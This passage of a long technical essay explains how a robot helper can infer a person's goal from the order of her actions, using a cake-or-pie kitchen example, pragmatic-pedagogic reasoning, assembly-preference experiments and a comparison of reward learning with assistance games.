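A robot could also respond to odd behaviour by trusting its own inference less. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes a formula that lowers confidence about a person's goal when their actions look suboptimal. This is sensible when a cook is confused, but if she takes the chocolate first on purpose, accepting a suboptimal order to signal her preference, the formula would weaken the inference she wants the robot to make.

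### Learning preferences over the sequence itself

If people like some sequences better than others, the reward contains a term that depends on both the order and the person. That term does not cancel, so even a complete sequence is informative. The robot learns from it how this person likes to work, which helps it hand her the right part at the right time. Assembly tasks are good for studying this because everybody builds the same object, so the order cannot reflect different end products.

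In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) recorded 18 people as each built an IKEA bookcase from 17 parts with 32 connections. The researchers gave no instructions about the order, but asked participants to plan ahead and work as fast as they could. The connections allow more than 24! sequences, a 24-digit number, but participants' orders varied much less than this. Fourteen of the 18 made all the connections between boards consecutively, and the researchers found three dominant orders for the main stages.

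People also ordered the steps within a stage differently. When connecting the shelves, some attached every shelf on one side before starting on the other, while others finished both sides of each shelf in turn. The researchers therefore grouped people twice, first by the order of the stages and then by the order of steps inside a stage. For a new person, the program used Bayes' rule to estimate her group from her steps so far, and predicted which part she would need next.

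They tested this by leaving out one participant at a time. Grouping people by their individual connections predicted the next part correctly 69.3 per cent of the time. Grouping by stages raised this to 79.6 per cent, and the two-stage method raised it to 82.0 per cent. Accuracy fell where people who had worked identically until then began to differ, because their earlier actions could not distinguish them, just as the robot in the kitchen learns nothing from the flour.

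An online assembly game then tested whether the predictions were useful. Among the 52 players who finished every round and the survey, help based on the two-stage method cut the average completion time by about 17 per cent, from 66.9 to 55.8.

A second experiment tested whether such preferences carry over from one task to another. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues had 19 graduate students do a short 6-step assembly and a 17-step assembly of a model aeroplane. The program learned each person's preferences from the short task only and used them to predict the order of their steps in the long one.

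It described every step by six features. Two recorded whether the step used the same part or the same tool as the step before. The other four combined the step's physical or mental effort, as rated by the participant, with how much of the task was already complete. Somebody who likes to leave hard work for later gets a higher total reward from a sequence that puts it late. The description of the current state included the last two actions so that the program could distinguish two orders that led to the same half-built aeroplane and assign them different total rewards.

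The learned preferences predicted 86.6 per cent of the steps. Picking at random among the possible steps scored 54.3 per cent, and the same six features with random weights scored 82.8 per cent. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the choice of features and the constraints of the task, and knowledge of the individual added about 4 percentage points. This knowledge was more useful at the start, when most options were open. The program predicted the first step correctly for 11 of the 19 people, while guessing would be right for about one in three.

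Some of the program's mistakes arose because, as in the kitchen, more than one explanation fit the order of actions. One participant left the physically hard steps of the short task until last. Those steps also needed more concentration, so the program inferred that the participant preferred to leave mentally hard steps for later too, and it got some of its predictions for the aeroplane wrong. Another participant left the propeller hub until the end, apparently because the propellers might break during the remaining work, and none of the six features covered fragile parts.

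In both experiments, the people whose orders the program learned from worked without a robot, so they had none to signal to. A literal robot might be able to learn from the regularities in their orders. These regularities may not be preferences in the strict sense, because the researchers had asked people to plan for speed, and some participants may just have had different ideas about which order was fastest.

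### Observations that would separate the explanations

Suppose a cook keeps starting her cakes with chocolate. More than one explanation may fit what she does on ordinary baking days, but changing the kitchen can help tell them apart. The table gives the first move to expect after each of two changes, made separately.

| Why she starts with the chocolate | The chocolate moves next to the flour | The helper leaves |
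|---|---|---|
| It stands nearer than the robot thinks | Either one | Chocolate |
| She wrongly believes the flour is further away | Either one | Chocolate |
| Habit | Chocolate, at least for a while | Chocolate |
| She likes that sequence | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| She is signalling | Chocolate, now at no extra cost | Usually flour |

Two pairs of explanations need another test. If someone shows the cook where the flour really is, without moving anything, she should change her order if she was mistaken about its location, but not if she started with the chocolate because its cupboard was convenient. To separate habit from liking, someone could make the chocolate much harder to reach. A cook who merely likes starting with it should stop as soon as she knows that the extra effort outweighs the enjoyment. Gershman and colleagues explain that habits adjust only after a person has experienced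 the consequences of the change.

Removing the helper can be a misleading test for signalling when the two partners could swap jobs. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) describes somebody who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and does not trust it with glass. She might take the glasses first so that the robot doesn't handle them. Without the robot, she would have no reason to hurry, so her order would change even though she had never been signalling. The kitchen example avoids this problem because the robot fetches only the vessel.

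A cleaner test is to keep the helper in the room and tell it the dessert in advance, where the cook can hear. If she was signalling, she can go back to flour first, which now brings the pair 9 instead of 8, whereas if she was protecting her glasses, she would keep to the same order as before.

Each of these tests needs several days of baking, because one cake that starts with chocolate is only weak evidence of a special reason for starting that way. A literal human with β = 1 starts a cake with chocolate 27 per cent of the time, but would do so five times in a row by chance only about once in 700 runs of five cakes.

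## What the order reveals if the human is expected to signal

If a robot has reason to think that the cook chooses her first move partly to inform it, it should stop treating an early trip for the chocolate as a slip. This makes the chocolate even stronger evidence of cake than it was for the literal robot. The change is larger for the flour, since the literal robot learned nothing from it and a robot that expects signals can take it as evidence of pie.

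A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer from them, and a pragmatic robot interprets actions as those of a pedagogic human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applied both ideas to assistance games, adapting a model of teaching from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). In that model, a teacher picks examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, and a learner who knows this can conclude more.

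### Four steps of reasoning

The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a human who ignores the robot and stop after four steps, labelled H0, R1, H2 and R3. Their formulas use Q_O(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the total the pair would get if they took actions a_H and a_R and the robot knew the goal from then on. In the kitchen, these totals are the payoffs in the original table. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

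1. **The solitary human (H0)** is the literal human of the previous section. She values each move by what it would bring her alone:

   π_H0(a_H | s; θ) ∝ exp(β_H Q_H0(s, a_H; θ)).

2. **The literal robot (R1)** assumes that it is watching H0 and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

   b_R1⁺(θ | a_H) ∝ b(θ) π_H0(a_H | s; θ).

   It then responds, with some noise of its own, according to the average payoff under that belief:

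   π_R1(a_R | a_H) ∝ exp(β_R Σ_θ b_R1⁺(θ | a_H) Q_O(s, a_H, a_R; θ)).

3. **The pedagogic human (H2)** anticipates R1. She values a move by averaging the pair's payoff over R1's possible responses:

   Q_H2(s, b, a_H; θ) = Σ π_R1(a_R | a_H) Q_O(s, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over a_R,

   π_H2(a_H | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β_H Q_H2(s, b, a_H; θ)).

4. **The pragmatic robot (R3)** assumes that it is watching H2:

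   b_R3⁺(θ | a_H) ∝ b(θ) π_H2(a_H | s, b; θ).

   It takes the action with the highest average payoff under this belief.

The real robot simulates the first three steps and acts on the fourth. The starting point matters because this kind of mutual reasoning generally has several solutions, and Shafto and colleagues point out that a starting distribution is enough to select one. Here, that distribution comes from the solitary human.

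The third step differs from teaching because the human in an assistance game cares about the dessert, while the teacher that Shafto and colleagues describe cares only about what the learner ends up believing. Suppose she wants pie and the robot already expects pie. Starting with apples would raise a literal robot's belief in pie from 0.80 to above 0.99, so a teacher would prefer it to starting with flour. She would start with flour, because the robot brings the dish in either case and starting with apples lowers her reward by 1.

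### The pragmatic calculation in the kitchen

Suppose again that cake has a prior probability of 0.2. Let β_H be 1, and let the literal robot always choose the response it expects to be best. The four steps then give these numbers:

| | Flour first | Chocolate first | Apples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 does this if she wants cake | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| H0 does this if she wants pie | 0.727 | 0.005 | 0.268 |
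| R1's belief in cake | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.005 |
| R1's response | Dish | Tin | Dish |
| Value to H2 if she wants cake | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Value to H2 if she wants pie | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| H2 does this if she wants cake | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.0003 |
| H2 does this if she wants pie | 0.731 | 0.0001 | 0.269 |
| R3's belief in cake | 0.016 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 |

If the human is expected to signal, she starts with the chocolate 95 per cent of the time when she wants cake, compared with 27 per cent if she ignored the robot. When she wants pie, she has more reason to avoid the chocolate, because she would pick up the wrong filling, the robot would respond with the wrong vessel, and the pair would get 0. Starting with the chocolate is therefore about 10,600 times more likely when she wants cake than when she wants pie, up from 55 times if she ignored the robot, and the robot's belief that she wants cake rises above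 0.999.

A human who wants pie is now about 15 times more likely to start with the flour than one who doesn't. Seeing the human do so raises the robot's belief that they want pie from 0.80 to 0.98.

These figures assume that the human expects a literal robot that never errs. If she expects one that chooses its responses noisily, with β_R = 1, starting with flour when she wants cake is slightly less bad than with the literal robot, because the robot might wait or bring the tin anyway. Flour then raises the belief in pie only to 0.94, and chocolate raises the belief in cake to 0.9985.

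With a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic robot's firmer beliefs do not change what it does. Like the literal robot, it brings the tin after chocolate and the dish after flour, so the pair's payoff does not improve. The extra reasoning starts to help if cakes are rarer. Suppose the human bakes a cake only one time in fifty. Starting with chocolate then raises a literal robot's belief in cake to just 0.53, so the robot waits and the pair gets 6.5. The human who wants cake still prefers this to the 5 she would get by starting with flour. A pragmatic robot takes that preference into account, reaches a belief of 0.94 and brings the tin at once, for a payoff of 8.

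Adding more steps to the kitchen calculation changes nothing. The pragmatic robot responds to each first move as the literal robot did with a prior of 0.2, so a human who anticipated this would behave just like H2. In other problems, stopping early can make communication less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, compared a single round of mutual reasoning with rounds repeated until nothing changed. In one example, a speaker tells a listener how many of three apples are red, using sentences such as "two of the apples are red". The listener recovered the number every time with repeated reasoning, but only half the time with a single round. In their simulations, repeated reasoning also worked better when the two partners began with slightly different assumptions.

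### Why the ordinary order carries a message

The robot was about to bring the dish, so a human who wanted cake had a strong reason to correct it. If she fetches the flour anyway, she probably does not want cake. A literal robot misses this because it models the human as acting alone, with no reason to correct anybody.

The inference therefore depends on her having more reason to signal one dessert than the other. If cake and pie are equally likely, the robot would wait after flour, and a human has the same modest reason to signal whichever dessert she wants. Choosing flour first then leaves even a pragmatic robot's belief in pie at 0.5. The inference is also weaker when signalling takes more effort, because a human who wants cake has more reason not to signal. If the detour takes 4 extra units of effort instead of 1, choosing flour first raises the belief in pie only from 0.80 to 0.89.

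People reason this way when they interpret language. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a game with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. A speaker who can mention either the hat or the glasses says that her friend has glasses. Two faces fit, but people tend to choose the one with glasses only, because a speaker who meant the face with both would have mentioned the hat.

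The calculation has the same structure as the kitchen's, with dictionary meanings in place of the solitary human:

- A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces a probability of 1/2. After "hat" he is certain.
- A speaker who chooses words in proportion to the belief they produce says "hat" two thirds of the time for the face with both, and "glasses" one third of the time. For the face with glasses only, she always says "glasses".
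- A listener who anticipates this speaker and hears "glasses" gives the face without the hat a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, derive the inference from "some" to "not all" in the same way. In experiments that Goodman and Frank review, listeners also considered how much effort the alternative message would have taken the speaker, as the pragmatic robot does with the detour. The evidence for longer chains of reasoning is mixed. Participants mostly performed at chance in games that required them, but about 15 per cent of people showed signs of deeper reasoning in one later experiment. The four-step chain in the kitchen has no more steps than the one in the game with the faces.

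A human can signal a preference by waiting. In a simulated kitchen that Fisac and colleagues designed, a human wants soup but the robot expects salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, because a human who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A robot that interprets the same actions literally still expects salad, and the meal fails.

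Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each approach produces the right recipe when four are possible and all are equally likely at the start. In the literal version, the human also acts without considering what the robot infers.

| Human's rationality | Literal pair | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

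These rates come from pairs whose policies already account for each other, and the comparison changes both partners at once, so it does not show how much the robot's interpretation contributes by itself. The first row shows how much the method depends on a fairly consistent human. If she often fails to add spinach when she wants salad, the robot can infer little from its absence.

What a person leaves out is informative only if she knew about the alternative and was free to choose it. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether young children take this into account. They gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. For one group, an adult announced that she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak. For a second group, she did the same but then said she had to stop and deal with something else. For a third, she seemed to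 discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

Children who had seen the complete lesson found an average of 0.72 of the toy's other three functions, compared with 1.3 after the interrupted lesson, 1.2 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration. They also tried fewer kinds of action on the toy. They behaved as if a knowledgeable teacher who showed one function would have shown any others. Children mostly did not assume this when the adult had been interrupted or seemed not to know the toy.

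A pragmatic robot needs the same caution. If the cook does not know that a helper is watching, or the chocolate cupboard is blocked that morning, the robot should keep its belief in pie at 0.80 when she starts with flour. Otherwise it may become too confident. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that expects signals, sees somebody keep to the pavement, and becomes too sure that walking on the grass is forbidden.

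### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

In the kitchen, a literal robot could respond well to the chocolate without expecting the human to use it as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify tasks where the human cannot correct a literal robot in one step, however rational the robot assumes she is. This can happen when every move that would be best for her true goal if she were alone would also be best for another goal.

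Call the true goal θ* and the other θ′. Suppose that a solitary human has k equally good moves for θ* and m for θ′, and that the robot sees a move that belongs to both sets. As β_H grows, she settles on her best moves and splits her choices evenly among them. The probability of the observed move approaches 1/k under θ* and 1/m under θ′. Putting these values into Bayes' rule gives the highest belief that the robot can approach in the limit of perfect rationality:

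b⁺(θ* | a) → m b(θ*) / [ m b(θ*) + k b(θ′) ].

This limit is below 1 if θ′ had a nonzero prior. With more than two goals, the robot discards every goal for which the move is not among the best, divides each remaining goal's prior by that goal's number of best moves, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Flour is the only best first move for both desserts, so k and m are both 1 and starting with flour leaves the robot's belief at its prior. The ceiling does not apply to chocolate because it is a much worse first move for pie than for cake.

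The building task with four blocks offers no such escape. Call its two possible shapes the "side shape", which needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the "top shape", which needs one of them on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

| Human's block, then robot's block | She wants the side shape | She wants the top shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
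| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A solitary human who wants the side shape has one good move, and one who wants the top shape has two. If the robot starts with a belief b in the side shape and sees a block at the side, its belief can approach at most 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.2, that limit is one third.

Whenever b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the literal robot adds a block on top and builds the top shape. If the human puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that she wants the top shape and finishes it with a block at the side. A human who wants the side shape therefore gets the wrong shape whatever she does, which is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term.

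### How a pedagogic human gets past the ceiling

A human who wants the top shape can place either block first if she is alone. Once she considers the robot, the two moves are no longer equally good. Let x be the probability that the literal robot answers a side block with another side block, and y the probability that it answers a top block with another top block. Her expected payoffs are then:

- for the side shape, 2x from a side block and −2y from a top block
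- for the top shape, 2(1 − x) from a side block and 2(1 − y) from a top block

With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, x is about 0.34 and y is about 0.12. The robot errs less often after a top block because nobody who wanted the side shape would place one. A human who wants the top shape therefore expects 1.76 from a top block and 1.32 from a side block, so she prefers the top block. The side block then signals the side shape, although nothing in the task required it to.

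Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for any prior between 0 and 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the side shape after a side block approaches 1 as β_H grows. With b = 0.2, this belief is about 0.31 at β_H = 1, 0.71 at β_H = 5 and 0.95 at β_H = 10. At β_H = 1, the human acts too inconsistently for the belief to exceed 0.33, the literal robot's upper limit.

This result depends on the imagined literal robot making errors. If it always picked its best response and b were below one third, it would complete the top shape after either block, so x and y would both be 0. The human would then have no reason to prefer either block, and no signal would emerge. With a little noise in the robot's choices, the top block becomes slightly better for getting the top shape, and a perfectly rational human acts on any advantage, however small.

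Real people may not signal reliably, because the advantage of choosing the top block can be very small. At β_R = 1 the advantage is 0.44, and a human who wants the top shape needs a β_H of about 10 to choose the top block 99 per cent of the time. At β_R = 10 the advantage shrinks to about 0.0025, and she would need a β_H of about 1,800. The advantage is also small when the robot's responses are very noisy, since a robot that ignores what it sees gives her little reason to prefer either block. The kitchen signal is more robust, because a human who wants cake gains 3 by starting with chocolate even if the literal robot never errs.

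The chain also can't distinguish two moves unless the literal robot reads them differently. Bergen and colleagues prove that if a literal listener interprets two messages identically, no amount of this reasoning will separate them, even if one costs more. The same applies to the cook. Suppose she could take the flour from the cupboard or from a bag in the cellar, and the longer trip would take the same extra effort for either dessert. The pair might benefit from a rule that cellar flour means cake, but a chain that starts with the solitary human never produces it. People can sometimes find such rules anyway. Bergen and colleagues cite experiments in which partners who met for a single exchange used the more expensive message for the rarer meaning.

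### The theorem and the algorithm

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then ask when the four steps give the best possible pair of policies for the whole game, including everything after the first exchange. Their theorem has two conditions:

- For every goal, the pedagogic human's best moves must all differ from her best moves for every other goal.
- Each of those moves must be free in the sense of zero-cost pedagogy, so that signalling loses the pair nothing.

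If the first condition holds, any best move by a perfectly rational pedagogic human makes the pragmatic robot certain of her goal. If the second also holds, the pair can then earn as much as a fully informed team. No policies can do better than that for any goal, so theirs are optimal. Neither partner can gain by changing policy alone, because both receive the same reward, which is already at its maximum.

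Under the first condition, every goal needs at least one move of its own, so a human with three possible first moves can distinguish at most three desserts. The house-building task that Laidlaw and colleagues studied has far too many goals for a single move to distinguish. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case where a move only narrows down the goals, and the human would need several rounds to signal one.

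Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the signals together:

1. It works out what a perfectly rational solitary human would do for each goal.
2. For each possible human move, it computes the literal robot's belief and noisy response, and from these the move's value to the pedagogic human under each goal.
3. It assigns to each goal the moves with the highest value.
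4. It stops and reports failure if two goals share a move, or if an assigned move would prevent the pair from earning the full-information payoff.
5. Otherwise it returns the list of goals and their moves. The robot looks up the human's move in the list and acts as if it had known that goal all along.

The running time grows in proportion to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. In the kitchen this is 2 × 3 × 3, or 18 combinations. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as no slower than planning for a team that already knows the goal. Solving a general assistance game exactly is much harder, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold.

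They illustrated the theory with simulations of the building task. As the human became more rational, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the predicted ceiling for each prior they tried. The pragmatic robot's belief crossed one half and approached certainty, with β_R set to 1. Another simulation started with a belief of 0.01 in the side shape and varied the noise of both partners. The boundary between low and near-certain belief followed the predicted pattern, in which the human had to be more rational if the literal robot was either very noisy or very reliable. These simulations confirm the formulas for a task with two goals and two moves. They involve no real people, so they cannot show whether a human would choose the blocks as H2 does.

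### Where the guarantee stops

In the kitchen, with cake at 0.2, the pedagogic human does best to start with chocolate for cake and flour for pie. The two desserts therefore have separate signals, and the algorithm passes the first check. It fails the second because starting with chocolate yields at most 8, compared with 9 under full information. The guarantee covers choices between equally good orders, so it excludes this signal for cake.

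The theorem would apply if the kitchen were changed slightly so that the chocolate stood next to the flour. A human who wanted cake could then start with either ingredient without losing any reward. Starting with chocolate would still signal cake, starting with flour would still signal pie, and the pair would get 9 for either dessert.

The four steps can still give a good answer when the check fails. With the chocolate in its old place and perfectly rational partners, they lead the human to signal only when she wants cake. This is the best policy at these odds, averaging 8.8. The theorem cannot establish that it is best, because its proof depends on the team matching the fully informed team's average of 9.

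If cake and pie are equally likely, the same reasoning leaves the pair with a lower score than it could get. The literal robot would wait after flour, so the pedagogic human fetches the chocolate for cake and the apples for pie, and the pair gets 8 every time. If flour signalled pie and chocolate signalled cake, the pair would get 9 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 8.5. The chain of reasoning never reaches this arrangement because both kinds of human are equally likely to fetch flour at every step, so the robot keeps waiting after it and the human keeps avoiding it.

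Finding the best pair in such cases requires a method that compares whole policies. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) developed an exact method that works even when signalling hinders the task. It uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant, including the goal, to reduce the complexity of earlier exact methods by an exponential factor. It also works with humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems they solved with it, the human again chose actions that taught the robot her goal, and the robot interpreted them accordingly.

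## Why learning the reward separately from acting leaves no place for the signal

So far the robot has interpreted the human's first move and chosen a vessel while she was still cooking. Many systems that learn people's preferences instead use one process to estimate a reward function from human behaviour or feedback, and a separate process to act on the estimate. This approach, called reward learning, doesn't naturally accommodate an early trip for the chocolate, because the trip helps only if the robot can learn from it and still choose the vessel.

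### Two processes and one estimate

The estimating process can use demonstrations, comparisons between two behaviours, or answers to questions. On TalkRL, Shah described its output as a guess about the reward, possibly spread over several candidate reward functions. The acting process takes this guess as given and maximises the expected reward under it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually learns the reward separately from acting. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers mostly treat it as a single-agent problem, and that for language models, people compare conversations that differ only in the last message. The system then learns to produce single replies that people rate highly, which discourages it from asking what the user meant.

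Shah's argument is about how the robot behaves once it is in the kitchen, not how designers trained it. The same kinds of feedback could train either a robot that learns first and acts afterwards or one that keeps learning as it acts.

Learning the reward separately from acting does no harm if all the information arrives before the robot has to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will get no more information does best by acting on the mean of its belief about the reward. In the kitchen, however, the useful information arrives on the day itself. Suppose the estimating process has months of data on the human and estimates that she wants cake one day in five. The acting process uses that figure without revising it during the day, so it brings the dish whatever she fetches. If she wants cake, she gets 5 by starting with the flour and only 4 by signalling with the chocolate,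 since the signal no longer changes what the robot brings.

A robot that will not revise its estimate also has no reason to wait. If the desserts are equally likely, it would average only 5.5 by waiting, less than by guessing at once, because it would lose 1.5 and still have to guess.

### Learning and helping in the same episode

Shah contrasts reward learning with assistance, where one process both learns the reward and chooses actions. As in any assistance game, the robot tries to maximise the human's true reward throughout, and it learns about that reward because learning helps it do so.

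The robot in the pie example can make the crust before it asks Alice about the filling, because the crust is the same for apple, blueberry and cherry. Its choice of filling then depends on her answer. An acting process with a fixed reward estimate cannot form such a plan, because it cannot represent an answer that will come later. If the right pie were worth 10 and a wrong one −8, this process would expect to lose 2 by picking a filling at random, so it would not start on the crust.

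Planning and learning together also helps the robot choose which questions to ask. As Shah told TalkRL, a household robot that only learns the reward might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide from invading Martians. All three questions bear on what she wants, but a robot that also considers its plans wouldn't ask about Martians until an invasion seemed likely.

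In the kitchen, the most important benefit is that the robot can learn from what a person is doing and help with the same task. Shah describes this as learning within a single episode, meaning one run of the task. A reward learner could watch a person make a whole cake and then help with the next one, which is enough if she always wants cake. If her choice changes from day to day, the robot can only learn from yesterday's cake how often she bakes one. It needs to see her first move today to infer what she wants today.

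People often suggested to Shah that the two processes could take turns, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting. He says this does not work because the processes still do not communicate. In the pie example, they would need to communicate about when to ask about the filling. If the acting turn is long, the robot finishes the crust and adds a filling it has guessed. If the turn happens to end after the crust, the robot can ask in time, but only by luck.

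In the kitchen, alternating between learning and acting recovers some of what is lost, because the robot can use what it has already learned. If a learning step follows each of the human's moves, the chocolate raises a literal robot's belief in cake from 0.2 to 0.93. The acting process then brings the tin, and the pair gets 8. But the robot still cannot plan around what it is about to learn. Suppose the desserts are equally likely and she starts with flour. The acting process compares guessing now with waiting and guessing later, because it does not account for the next learning step. It therefore guesses now, and the pair averages 7 instead of 7.5.

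### Treating the chocolate as an answer

The cake move might still fit into reward learning if the estimating process treated it as a familiar kind of evidence. The simplest way to try this is to imagine that the robot asked "cake or pie?" and that the chocolate is her reply.

Shah says that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if the task has two phases and the human only communicates in the first. Bringing the chocolate early breaks both conditions, because it changes what is on the counter and happens after the cooking has begun. It also adds only 1 to her effort, since the cake needs chocolate anyway, whereas a message with no other use would take a whole trip.

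Leaving out these losses leads to wrong predictions. If answering lost no reward, a human who wanted to be understood would always answer, so she would start with the filling for pies as well as cakes. When pie has probability 0.8, this would give the pair 8 on average instead of 8.8. A robot that expected an answer every time would also mistake the flour for a missing reply, when it is good evidence for pie.

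If the designers added the effort of the trip and the changed counter to their model of the question, answering would be a step of the recipe with its own effect on the reward, and the questioning phase would be part of the cooking.

### Treating the chocolate as an expert demonstration

A learner could instead treat the whole sequence as a demonstration by an expert baker. Learners of this kind usually assume that the expert does the task efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this assumption rules out much ordinary teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long, though neither is part of making a cup efficiently.

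A learner that assumes perfect efficiency looks for a reward function under which no other behaviour would have been better. If someone starts a cake with chocolate, neither dessert's reward function fits, because starting with flour is better by 1 for both, so the learner has to relax one of its assumptions.

The learner could infer that she is less rational than it had assumed, but then the more reliably she signals, the less weight the robot gives the signal. If she signals on every cake day, the β that best fits those days is about 0.28. At that value, seeing chocolate first raises the robot's belief in cake from 0.2 to only 0.43, so it waits instead of bringing the tin.

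Alternatively, the learner could allow for a richer reward. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to her getting enjoyment worth 2 from starting a cake with chocolate. With β = 1, she is 2.7 times as likely to start a cake with chocolate if she enjoys doing so as if she does not. The probability that she enjoys it rises to 0.69 after three such cakes and 0.94 after five.

The acting process later uses this estimate to bake a cake for her on its own. Because it acts on the mean of the belief, it should start with chocolate once the average enjoyment is above the extra cost of 1, which happens after the third cake. From then on the robot copies the detour every time, even though there is nobody to inform, and she loses 1 on each cake.

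Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe the same kind of mistake. In their example, somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of the days. A model based on the person's actual goal could be right every day, but a small error in it might bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Training for accurate predictions may therefore favour the wrong explanation. They also suggest that a learner watching somebody repeatedly forget a password might infer that the person wants to reset it.

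The kitchen learner has a harder problem because the right explanation is not among those it can consider. It can consider different desserts, tastes and levels of rationality, but it always assumes that the human is cooking alone.

### Treating the chocolate as a choice from a set

The formalism of Jeon and colleagues, which the literal robot used earlier, is flexible enough to get further. Its name is reward-rational choice, and it has three parts:

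- The choice set C contains everything the human could have done or said.
- The grounding function ψ links each option to behaviour by the robot, either a single trajectory ξ (a complete course of states and actions) or a distribution over several. This is necessary because the reward function r assigns values to trajectories, and an instruction or a press of a button has no value of its own.
- The likelihood states how probable each choice is, for a noisily rational human:

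P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ξ) | ψ(c)]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[r(ξ) | ψ(c′)]).

The sum runs over all the options in C, and E averages over the trajectories that ψ assigns to an option. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a belief about the reward. The method covers a wide range of feedback:

| What the human does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | Those two behaviours | The behaviour itself |
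| Gives a demonstration | Everything she could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Turns the robot off, or leaves it on | Off, or no intervention | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned trajectory |
| Gives an instruction | All the instructions she might have given | Every trajectory that fits the words, with equal probability |

When somebody turns the robot off, the robot can infer that standing still was probably better than what it was about to do. A robot that stays where it is obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay. The formalism captures this reasoning because the likelihood compares each instruction with the alternatives.

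In the kitchen, the choice set of flour, chocolate or apples is easy to write down, but the grounding is difficult. If the human wants cake, fetching the chocolate first can be worth as much as 8 or as little as 4, depending on what the robot does next, so the option has no definite value until ψ specifies the robot's response.

Suppose ψ specifies that the robot brings the dish after flour or apples, and consider three possible responses to chocolate. With β = 1 and a prior of 0.2 for cake, the likelihood gives these results:

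| Assumed response to chocolate | Belief in cake after chocolate | Belief in pie after flour | Best response to chocolate under that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0.93 | 0.80 | Tin |
| Wait | 0.995 | 0.94 | Tin |
| Tin | Above 0.999 | 0.98 | Tin |

The first row assumes that the robot will stick to its plan of bringing the dish whatever she does. The resulting beliefs are exactly those of the literal robot, because a fixed vessel changes the value of all three options by the same amount. But a robot that assigns cake a probability of 0.93 should bring the tin, which contradicts the assumption. The second row has the same problem. In the third row, the assumed response is the best one given the resulting beliefs, which are those of the pragmatic robot in the previous section.

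The cake move is hard to fit into the formalism. The likelihood can represent the signal, but what the chocolate means depends on how the robot responds, which depends on the robot's belief, which depends on what the chocolate means. The usual kinds of feedback avoid this circularity because the designers can fix what each option means before the robot infers anything. The off switch refers to a trajectory the robot has already planned, and the instruction has the ordinary meaning of its words.

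One case on Jeon and colleagues' list comes closer. A designer may write down a reward function that works in the training environments but is not quite what they want. Under the formalism, interpreting this function means working out how a robot would behave in training if it took the function literally. Much like the imagined literal robot in the four-step chain, this robot provides a first response from which the reasoning can start.

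The formalism also combines evidence in a way that doesn't fit a signaller. To learn from several choices, Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of those choices, which assumes that each choice depends on the reward but not on the earlier choices. But if a signaller has already told the robot that she wants cake, she starts with flour, even though her dessert and her options are the same as before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the human's policy depend on the robot's current belief, as well as on her goal and the state of the task.

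### When the choice set is wrong

Even if the grounding is right, the robot may be mistaken about what the human could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she did not notice the cheaper one. If a robot assumes she saw both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

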